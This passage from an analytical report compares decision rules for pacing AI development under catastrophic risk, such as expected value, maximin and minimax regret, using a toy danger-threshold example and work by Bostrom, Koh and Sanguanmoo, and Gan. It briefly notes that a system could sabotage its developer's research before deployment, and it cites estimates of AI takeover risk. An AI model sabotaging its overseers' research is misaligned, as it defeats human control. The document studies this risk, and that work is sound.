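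Longer lives change the result much more. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the cutoff for faster growth with γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that deaths avoided are in the same units as deaths from a catastrophe, while extra consumption has diminishing returns. As people stop discounting the future, the cutoff falls to zero without the gain in lifespan, because an endless future is at stake, but it can rise above 90% with the gain, because all those future people would live longer too.

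Jones leaves out safety work, which might make it better to wait. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends Jones's work for non-economists in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adding safety work and 2% growth that continues without AI. The added growth alone shortens the best running time in one case from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes the AI not worth running at all. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5% or 10% helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the risk reduction is the larger one. Otherwise the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of lower risk. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and in August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing is right.

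### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) extends the reasoning about longer lives. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and says that an analysis including future generations still needs to be done.

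His first calculation is short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability p of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable.

The 97% cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom later introduces a discount rate of 3% a year, and applying it to this first calculation lowers the cutoff to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to about 72%.

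Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. In the version without discounting, waiting a little longer pays as long as the yearly fall in p is greater than

0.025 × (1 − p) − 0.0007.

The first number is the yearly death rate today (1 in 40) and the last is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If it shrinks at 5% a year, it falls by only one percentage point in the first year, while about 2.5% of people die, so launching at once is best. If it shrinks at 20% a year, the best wait is about three years. If it halves every four months, the best wait is only about 16 months, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays at intermediate rates of progress. Gan uses a version of this condition in which the rate is unknown.

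Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A developer that can see the results does better than one with a fixed launch date, because it can launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures.

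In this report's example, Bostrom's model separates reaching a capability from deploying it. That is reasonable if the danger comes with deployment. But if a system can sabotage its developer's research before anyone deploys it, the danger threshold lies in the stage before deployment, which Bostrom would move through quickly, and the pause comes too late.

Several critics reject the premises. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add that a failed launch could leave people in permanent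 servitude, which may be worse than death. They also ask why the main calculation gives so little room to medical research that might extend lives without superintelligence.

Bostrom replied there that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that philosophers normally work out what one component of a complicated ethics implies. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He also argued that governments in practice put little weight on people who don't exist yet.

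Most of these objections are about the size of the loss. A person who counts only their own remaining life would lose 40 years in a catastrophe and could otherwise gain more than a thousand. Once future generations count, L can be larger than any gain, and Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work allowed very long delays if they lower the risk of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder concludes from the same difference that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, and that giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the total risk.

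No choice of L can satisfy the demand for consent, because expected value adds up gains and losses across people whether or not those who bear the risk agreed to it. The distribution of those gains and losses matters to consent, since Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

### Where the probabilities come from

Equal odds depend on how one describes the possibilities, so they are not a neutral way to express ignorance. Suppose each capability level takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. If a developer spreads the probability evenly over amounts of computing power instead of over levels, nearly all of it falls on the highest levels, which span nearly all the computing power. At L = 100, the third step then has a crossing probability of about one in eleven million, and the developer should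 climb to level 8. A developer who knows equally little about the threshold but gives each level equal odds should stop at level 2.

Bostrom's model of safety tests has the same weakness. Since nobody knows how dangerous the first system would be, he assigns equal probability to seven risk levels between 1% and 99%. Their average is 50%, which is a strong assumption about AI risk. A list with more values under 1% would have seemed just as neutral and would have favored launching sooner.

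Climate economists face this difficulty too. Titton (2026) notes that it is hard to assign prior probabilities to many climate tipping points, and studies the losses this uncertainty causes. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) model a policymaker who dislikes not knowing the odds, in addition to disliking risk, and find that this raises the optimal carbon tax. Their policymaker no longer follows plain expected value. Other decision rules use several sets of probabilities instead of one.

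Defenders of expected value can cite Friedman and Savage's point that every choice implies a probability anyway. This is partly right in the example. A developer that cares about expected value, accepts L = 100 and takes the third step must believe that the crossing probability is at most 1/103. Asking the developer whether it really believes that is useful even if nobody knows the exact probability.

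But we can't infer enough from the choice to support the defense. If a developer stays at 2, we learn only that it puts the probability at 1/103 or more, so its estimate could be 1% or 90%. An observer who doesn't know L learns even less, because the same third step makes sense with L = 4 and a crossing probability of 10%. The inference also works only if the developer is maximizing expected value. A developer could instead stay at 2 to rule out the worst case, without using a probability.

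People also make choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they expect more than 30. Savage's followers regard this as a mistake, while others regard it as a reasonable preference for known odds.

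The defense is stronger when a developer makes many decisions. Suppose a company refuses a 0.5% risk of catastrophe in one project and accepts a 2% risk in another for the same benefit. It could get that benefit at a quarter of the risk by swapping the two decisions. Writing down probabilities, even poor ones, helps expose such inconsistencies. It doesn't show that the probabilities are right, and a developer whose probabilities are consistent but badly wrong could still cross the threshold.

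### Fat tails

So far L has been a known number. If L is uncertain, the stopping rule uses its average instead, but sometimes L has no finite average.

Suppose that crossing the threshold causes a loss of 10 with probability 90%, a loss of 100 with probability 9%, a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.9%, and so on. Each possibility adds 9 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many, so the expected loss is infinite. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. The highest acceptable probability of crossing the threshold on the next step is then zero, so the developer should refuse any step that isn't certainly safe. But if staying put also has some tiny chance of leading to the same losses, its expected loss is infinite too, and comparing expected losses can't show which option is better.

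The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that estimating the severity of warming from limited data itself produces a fat tail. If well-being also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, people should be willing to give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst future. William Nordhaus and other critics replied that this result depends on well-being falling without limit, and that the expected loss is finite if well-being has a lower limit.

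With a floor, expected value gives an answer again, but the answer depends on where the floor is. If the losses in the example stop at one million, the expected loss is 55 and the cutoff for the third step is about 1.7%. If they stop at one trillion, the expected loss is 109 and the cutoff is about 0.9%. A developer that puts the crossing probability at 1.3% should therefore take the step in the first case and refuse it in the second. The decision changes because of outcomes with a probability of one in a hundred thousand or less.

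Jones treats extinction as a floor by setting the utility of being dead at zero. The loss is finite only because he discounts the future, so his cutoff for acceptable risk, in the case where lives do not get longer, falls to zero as the discounting disappears. Unlimited gains cause the opposite problem. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers utility functions with a ceiling.

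## Maximin: planning for the worst case that cannot be ruled out

Maximin picks the plan with the best worst-case payoff. It needs no probabilities for the location of the danger threshold and no limit on how bad the losses can get. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald called the rule reasonable when prior probabilities don't exist or the person deciding doesn't know them. Statisticians call the rule minimax because Wald wrote about losses, but minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest payoff.

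In the example, the developer chooses x to maximize

min over T of payoff(x, T),

where T runs over every location the developer hasn't ruled out. Plans 0, 1 and 2 never cross the threshold, so their worst payoffs are 0, 1 and 2. Every plan from 3 to 9 crosses it if T = 2.5, so its worst payoff is −L. The developer should therefore take two steps, whether L is 4 or 100. It should do so even if L is zero, because 2 is still better than 0.

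With equal odds, a developer maximizing expected value would also stop at level 2 if L = 100, but would go on to level 3 if L = 4. Under maximin, the benefits of going further make no difference. If level 3 were worth a thousand units instead of three, the developer would still stop at level 2.

### Ruling out locations

The plan depends only on the lowest location that the developer hasn't ruled out. If the developer rules out 2.5, it can go to level 3, and if it also rules out 3.5, it can go to level 4. But ruling out everything from 3.5 to 8.5 changes nothing as long as 2.5 remains possible. Evidence that makes 2.5 a thousand times less likely also changes nothing, unless the developer then rules it out. If 9.5 is the only other location left, ruling out 2.5 takes the plan from level 2 to level 9.

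If the developer has no known-safe range, the threshold could also be at 0.5 or 1.5. Every plan except staying at 0 then has a worst payoff of −L, so under maximin the developer can't take a single step. If the developer can't rule out having already crossed the threshold, and crossing it makes the damage unavoidable, every plan has the same worst payoff and maximin can't rank them.

Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a standard for dropping a location from the list of possibilities. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of precaution agree at least that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. But Sunstein points out that someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it some probability. A developer drawing up the list therefore has to make the judgment that maximin was supposed to avoid. Companies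 face the same problem when their policies require stronger safeguards for models whose danger they can't rule out.

Two advisers who put the probability that the third step crosses the threshold at 0.5% and 1.5% disagreed under expected value at L = 100. Under maximin, both recommend stopping at 2, unless one of them considers any probability under 1% too small to count. Their disagreement is then about the cutoff rather than the probability, and a developer that wants to continue has a strong incentive to set the cutoff high.

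### Using several sets of probabilities

A developer often knows something about the odds without knowing them exactly. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) adapts Wald's rule to this situation. The developer starts with a set of priors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible threshold location. They calculate each plan's expected value under every prior in the set, then pick the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. This is the same as maximizing ordinary expected value if the set contains only one prior, and the same as Wald's rule if it contains every possible prior, because one of those priors puts all the probability on the worst location for the plan.

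In the example, the third step is worth taking if the highest crossing probability in the set is below 1/(3 + L), the same cutoff as under expected value but applied to the most pessimistic estimate. At L = 4 the cutoff is 14%. A developer whose estimates run from 5% to 10% should take the step, since its lowest expected value is 2.3, compared with 2 for stopping. If the estimates run from 5% to 20%, the lowest expected value is 1.6 and the developer should stop, although the midpoint of 12.5% would have justified going on. At L = 100, the developer should stop given the two advisers' estimates of 0.5% and 1.5%. So the size of L matters again, and evidence can change the plan without ruling out a location.

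Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described. They proposed that a person betting on an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions considers several possible proportions and judges each bet by the one least favorable to it.

They also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions behaves as if they follow this rule with some set of priors. Three of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all plans consistently. The fourth is a taste for hedging, which means that someone indifferent between two plans likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, betting half the stake on red and half on black removes the uncertainty about the payoff from such an urn. The fifth is that mixing the same certain outcome into two plans doesn't change which one the person prefers.

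The theorem doesn't determine which priors belong in the set. This is a serious problem when a government has to act on the opinions of many experts. If it includes every expert's prior, a single adviser who is certain the threshold is at 2.5 is enough to keep the developer at level 2, as under Wald's rule. The government can leave some priors out, but then it has to explain why.

### Catastrophe on both sides

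So far, the developer has always had a safe place to stop. But suppose that if it stops below level 3, a careless rival sets the pace, and the developer's payoff is −150 wherever the threshold is. At L = 100, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Worst payoff | Expected value with equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | −150 | −150 |
| x = 3 | −100 | −9.875 |
| x = 5 | −100 | −34.375 |
| x = 9 | −100 | −86.375 |

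Maximin now rules out two steps, since −100 is better than −150. But it ranks every plan from three steps to nine equally, because they all cross the threshold if it is at 2.5. If the possible locations are equally likely, the risk of crossing is one in eight with three steps and seven in eight with nine, but that difference doesn't affect the worst case.

One way to break the tie, proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, is to compare the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. Applied to the eight locations, this rule selects three steps, because that plan crosses the threshold at only one location. Another way is to compare each plan's lowest expected value across a set of priors. If every prior in the set gives each location at least a 5% probability, that value is about −64 for three steps and −95 for nine, which also favors three steps.

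The first part of the answer is harder to fix. If the harm from the rival's recklessness were 99 instead of 150, maximin would again favor stopping, so the plan depends on which of two catastrophes is slightly larger, and people can only guess at the size of either. A single careless rival is also enough to change the plan, even if it is unlikely to cause harm, as long as the developer can't rule it out.

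This makes maximin easy to use for either side of the argument. Someone who wants to stop can point to a catastrophe that the next model might cause, and someone who wants to continue can point to a worse one that a rival might cause. Anthropic declines to bind itself unconditionally on the grounds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. That might well be right, but assessing it means asking how likely a careless rival is to take the lead and how much difference a careful leader would make, and maximin leaves out both questions.

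### When the worst case should decide

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had assumed that people who don't know their own place in society would choose its institutions by maximin. Harsanyi's reply, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), describes a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which they can take only if they fly there the next day. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, and the worst outcome of staying is a bad job. Maximin therefore requires them to stay, no matter how safe the plane is or how good the job is, and the same reasoning would forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

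Harsanyi argued that it is irrational to let one outcome decide everything, however unlikely it is. He allowed that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only where it leads to nearly the same choice as maximizing expected value. The example partly supports him. With equal odds, following maximin loses no expected value at L = 100 and only 0.125 units at L = 4. But if the threshold has a 1% chance of being at 2.5 and is otherwise at 9.5, going to 9 has an expected value of 7.91 even at L = 100. A developer that follows maximin stops at 2 and gives up about three quarters of that.

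This objection assumes the person knows roughly how likely the bad outcome is. The traveler does know, because airlines have flown millions of flights. Sunstein argues that critics who accuse maximin of infinite risk aversion are wrong under pure Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to ignore. He agrees they have a point when people know, for example, that the probability lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version handles that case better than Wald's. A traveler who believes the risk of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million can take the Chicago job, because even the higher risk is small enough to accept.

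The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, looked for the conditions under which maximin is reasonable. If option A brings either $100 or being shot, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can say anything about the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner adapts Rawls's account of such cases into a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a danger before anyone has proved it. Decision-makers should guard against the worst case when the threat is realistic, they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and they find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, expresses doubt that any single principle of this kind can capture our intuitions and argues that a set of precautionary practices from navigation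 does so better.

For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The developer in the example gets 2 units out of a possible 9. If the other seven include cures for diseases that would otherwise kill people, the developer can't claim to care little about them. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He also notes that when Gardiner's conditions are fully met, the advice is almost trivial, because anyone would accept a very small loss to avoid a possible catastrophe.

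Sunstein therefore replaces the condition about gains with a comparison between how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can often judge both without probabilities. At L = 100, stopping at 2 instead of 9 improves the worst payoff by 102 units and gives up at most 7. At L = 4, it improves the worst payoff by 6 and gives up at most 7. Maximin is convincing in the first case but weak in the second. It is also weak when there are many dangers, because a society that spent everything on eliminating one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to address less extreme harms with a 90% chance of happening.

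When the possible losses and gains are both huge, as many people believe they are for AI, Sunstein thinks that no simple rule is defensible and that someone has to use judgment. He considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. He also mentions experiments in which most people wanted to divide goods to maximize the average, provided that nobody fell below a minimum. A developer could similarly maximize expected value among the plans that never yield less than, say, −10. With equal odds, it would take three steps at L = 4 and two at L = 100. This seems to me a better rule than pure maximin, but someone has to choose the floor.

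People also disagree about why the worst case should get extra weight. One possible reason is that people dislike not knowing the odds. Another is that bad outcomes deserve more weight even when the odds are known, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this as the better basis for precaution. The choice of reason matters once research has reduced the uncertainty. Suppose that L is 4 and tests establish that the third step has exactly a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. A developer that was cautious only because it didn't know the odds should now take the step, which has an expected value of 2.93, but one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes might still refuse.

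### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

Economists have used worst-case reasoning to design rules for pacing AI, though they don't always apply it to the danger itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm that knows more about its technology than the regulator does and is keener to scale it up. In their starting model, the technology is either good or bad, and the firm and the regulator begin with the same probability that it is good. Scaling up increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if it is bad. The firm can scale up over time but can't scale back down.

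The firm's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's payoff, so it may keep an outsized share of the gains or feel only part of the losses. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, by scaling up and by waiting, but the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. The regulator can impose any system of taxes, subsidies and limits that depends on the firm's past choices and the regulator's own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the system with the highest guaranteed value, meaning society's expected payoff under the least favorable combination of the firm's private learning and preferences.

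The solution is an adaptive cap. At each date, the regulator works out the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go higher. The firm can choose any level up to the cap and pays nothing. The cap rises when the regulator learns that the technology is safer than it thought. After bad news the cap stays where it is, because nobody can undo past scaling.

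A simplified case with a single date shows why this works. Suppose that level x is worth x to society if the technology is good and −x²/2 if it is bad. If the probability that it is good is p, the best level for society is p/(1 − p). At p = 75%, the regulator sets the cap at 3. A firm that counts all gains double would prefer 6, so it stops at the cap. If private tests then lower the firm's estimate to 50%, it chooses level 2. The best level for society on that evidence is 1, but 2 is still better than 3. If the tests instead raise the estimate to 90%, the firm would prefer 18 and the best level for society is 9, but the cap holds the firm at 3, so society misses some benefits. If these are the only two possible results, the probability of the 90% estimate must be 5/8 and that of the 50% estimate 3/8, because the estimates have to average 75%. Society's expected payoff before the tests is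 then about 1.41, compared with 1.125 if the firm learns nothing and goes to 3. The guarantee holds only for this average. After the bad result, society's expected payoff is 0, which is less than the 1.125 the regulator expected when it set the cap.

*Technology Speed Limits* proves in its first theorem that no other system has a higher guaranteed value than the adaptive cap. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than running the technology itself, and the adaptive cap achieves exactly that value. In every other case the cap does at least as well, because the firm is more eager than society, so whenever the firm chooses to stay below the cap, society also benefits from the restraint.

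The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A firm might scale up or hold back just to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator might learn things that remove its original reasons for the policy, or lose interest in enforcing it once the technology has reached a high level. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. With finitely many levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that is time-consistent and has the highest guaranteed value. Any other policy with the same guarantee must impose the same cap, so it can differ only in the payments below the cap. If those payments fall as the firm climbs, they give it an incentive to keep climbing, and the regulator would do better to remove that incentive so that the firm can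 stop early.

A tax alone doesn't give the same protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes the worst case for a simple tax on research. The firm learns nothing for a while. Then each period without a disaster raises its optimism just enough for it to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The resulting losses to society have no limit, and a hard cap prevents them.

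However, these models apply the worst case only to what the firm privately learns and wants, and give the danger an ordinary probability. In the simplified case, the cap is 1 if the regulator thinks the technology is 50% likely to be good, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. A regulator that doesn't know this probability can't calculate the cap, and one that applied maximin to the danger as well would assume that the technology is bad and set the cap at zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them remain open questions. Their theorems do support using a hard limit instead of a tax once a regulator has a defensible estimate of the danger.

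### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan applies a worst-case standard to a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. A regulator might promise that the danger will not exceed a certain level in any month, which Gan calls a risk ceiling. It might also promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a certain number of months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises for every level of productivity it can't rule out.

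In the model, an AI lab divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, improving its models and doing safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of all later models by the same proportion. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The deadline allows 12 more months, so the lab has 30 months in total.

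Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would occur after about eleven days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower. If all computing power went to safety research, the logarithm of this reduction could grow by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan uses as a reference. The lab therefore needs at least

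ln(2.82/0.0492)/0.236 ≈ 4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

to make the final model safe enough. If research is less productive, it needs proportionally longer. Both promises can hold only if 17.2 months divided by the relative productivity is no more than 30, so productivity has to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the reference value. Below that, changing the order of the work or pausing at a better moment can't help, because there isn't enough time to learn what the ceiling requires.

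Even at 0.57, the lab may be unable to keep its promises, since the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan therefore looks for a policy that is certain to keep them. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the reference value. Gan leaves open whether the lab can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

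At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the reference productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no services until development ends in month 30. If better evidence lets the regulator rule out every productivity below the reference value, the lab can keep both promises with seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

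If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing, it can't promise any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. It is in the same position as the developer with no known-safe range. It could keep the deadline and accept more danger, or keep the ceiling and give up the deadline. In Gan's simulations, the delay from keeping the ceiling grows to 25 months at half the reference productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The regulator's promises depend on the lowest effect of safety research that it still considers possible, so measuring the average effect isn't enough to avoid choosing between the ceiling and the deadline.

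Gan takes the 18 months, the year of delay and the 75% risk from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. The project also judged that outside risk assessments and government limits would together reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats these measures as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. Each month of research at the usual level would have to reduce all later danger by 8.3%, and this is the reference productivity. Gan also cites lower estimates, from a group that put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25% and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Using these estimates leaves 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion as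 the danger.

The policy also depends on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge loses its value, spending the first year on safety meets both guarantees only if productivity is above the reference value. The ceiling is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a lab that stayed exactly at it for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. Under Gan's policy the risk is only 8%, because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

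Gan assumes that the regulator knows how dangerous each model would be without safety research. If the final model were ten times as dangerous as in this scenario, with the same ceiling and reference productivity, the minimum time would rise from 17.2 months to about 27. If it were a hundred times as dangerous, the minimum would be about 37 months, and no policy could keep both promises even at the reference productivity. A regulator that wants a guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on the danger as well as a lower bound on what safety research can achieve.

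## Minimax regret: limiting the largest shortfall from hindsight

Maximin keeps the developer at level 2 however much it could gain by going further. The statistician L. J. Savage thought maximin too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that he proposed a different rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. For each possible location of the danger threshold, Savage's rule compares each plan with the best plan for that location. The gap between their payoffs is the plan's regret, which is the amount the developer would have gained by knowing that location in advance.

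Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, the developer chooses x to minimize

max over T of [best payoff at T − payoff(x, T)],

where the best payoff at T is the highest that any available plan yields there.

### The regret table

Suppose the threshold is at 4.5. The best plan is to stop at level 4, which yields 4. A developer that stopped at 2 has a regret of 2. A developer that went to 5 crossed the threshold and received −4, so its regret is 8. In general, the regret of stopping short is the number of safe steps left untaken, and the regret of crossing is the number of safe steps there were plus L. At L = 4, this gives:

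| Plan | T = 2.5 | T = 3.5 | T = 4.5 | T = 5.5 | T = 6.5 | T = 7.5 | T = 8.5 | T = 9.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| x = 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| x = 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The developer should take three steps. Stopping at two risks missing seven safe steps, and going to four or five risks a larger loss from crossing the threshold. At L = 100, the largest regret is still 7 for two steps but rises to 102 for three, so the developer should stop at two.

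The answer changes at L = 5. If s is the highest level known to be safe and M is the highest level the developer can reach, one more step is worth taking when

s + L < M − s.

The left side is the regret if that step crosses the threshold. The right side is the regret of stopping at s if level M would have been safe. With s = 2 and M = 9, L has to be below 5.

In this example, expected value with equal odds gives the same cutoff as minimax regret at every level, but minimax regret doesn't need any odds. Spreading equal odds over computing power instead of levels changed the plan under expected value, but it doesn't change any of the regrets in the table.

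### Why delay counts as a loss

A developer that stops at 2 when 9 would have been safe loses seven units under minimax regret. Maximin treats the same choice as correct because it made the developer's worst payoff as high as possible. If x is the level reached by some date, going slower than necessary also counts as a loss under minimax regret. At L = 100, this loss is too small to matter compared with the loss from crossing the threshold.

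This caution depends on the sizes of the two losses. Suppose that L is 100 but level 9 is worth 200 units, perhaps because it brings cures for most diseases. Stopping at 2 now has a largest regret of 198, while going all the way to 9 has a largest regret of 108. By this rule the developer should go to 9, even though doing so crosses the threshold at seven of its eight possible locations and has an expected value of −62.5 if they are equally likely. But in the case with a careless rival, where maximin ranked three steps and nine equally, minimax regret clearly ranks three higher.

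Like maximin, the rule does not take into account how likely each location is. If 2.5 and 9.5 are the only locations still possible and L is 4, the largest possible regret is 7 for stopping at 2 and 6 for going to 9. Under this rule, the developer should therefore go to 9 even if it is 90% sure that the threshold is at 2.5.

A developer with some idea of the odds can apply the rule to a set of probability estimates instead. For each estimate, it works out how much expected value each plan would lose, compared with the best plan, if that estimate were right. For example, the two advisers put the risk of the third step at 0.5% and 1.5%, and the developer must choose between stopping at 2 and going to 3, with L = 100. Stopping loses 0.485 if the first adviser is right, and going loses 0.545 if the second is right, so the developer should stop. If the first adviser had said 0.2%, stopping would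 lose 0.794 if that adviser were right, so the developer should go. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would have the developer stop in both cases, because it uses only the more pessimistic estimate.

An adviser who is certain that the threshold is at 2.5 can still block the step, because going ahead would lose 102 if the adviser were right. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a version of minimax regret that multiplies each regret by a weight for how credible the estimate behind it is. With a weight of one in a thousand, the certain adviser's regret falls to about 0.1 and no longer determines the decision. The developer has to choose the weights, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing probabilities.

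### Plans that nobody would choose

Now suppose that L is 4 and the developer cannot go beyond level 5, perhaps because it lacks the computing power. The eight possible locations stay the same. The best the developer could have done is now 5, so the largest regret of stopping at 2 falls from 7 to 3. Taking three steps still has a regret of 6 if the threshold is at 2.5. The developer should therefore stop at 2, although taking three steps was better before.

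The plans that disappeared had largest regrets of 9 to 12, so the developer would never have chosen them. Removing only level 9 makes two and three steps equally good. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because each plan's score depends only on its own payoffs.

Many decision theorists consider this a serious defect, because a choice between two plans shouldn't depend on a third plan that nobody wants. Defenders can answer that the third plan is part of what was attainable. If level 9 is out of reach, a developer that stops at 2 gives up at most three steps instead of seven, so it has less reason to gamble. Dominitz and Manski find it appealing that maximum regret measures how far a plan can fall short of the best that could have been done, which depends on the plans available.

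This defense works well when physical facts determine which plans are available, but less well when people choose which plans to list. A company that wants to take the third step can add a very ambitious plan that it does not intend to follow, which increases the calculated regret of stopping at 2. Two committees that agree on everything about the third step could also disagree about whether to take it only because one is planning for the next two years and the other for the next ten.

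### Sticking to a plan

The list of available plans also shrinks as time passes. Suppose the developer has nine quarters and can climb one level a quarter. At the start, with L = 4, it plans to go to level 2, wait a year and then climb to level 3. Timing doesn't affect payoffs in the example, so this is as good as going straight to 3. After the wait, it has three quarters left and can reach level 5 at most. If it measures regret only against the plans still available, it should stay at 2, abandoning its original plan even though it has learned nothing about the threshold.

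If the developer keeps levels 6 to 9 in the comparison, it takes the third step as planned. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) examines whether to keep such options in the comparison once they are gone. Consequentialists think this is irrational, but people sometimes do count lost opportunities when they feel regret. The paper also characterizes when counting them guarantees a form of consistency over time.

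Either answer creates a problem for an AI developer. If the developer leaves lost opportunities out of its regret calculation, a pause can prolong itself, because waiting removes the high levels that made stopping look worse. If it includes them, it may take a risk for benefits it can no longer obtain.

Other rules can also lead people to abandon their own plans. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities* cites a result by Epstein and Le Breton that this is true of essentially every rule except maximizing expected utility. The usual remedy is to reason backward from the end and consider only plans that one would carry out. Even then, it is unclear which plans to compare when calculating regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a set of axioms to derive a form of minimax regret that is consistent over time.

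### Tests of unknown quality

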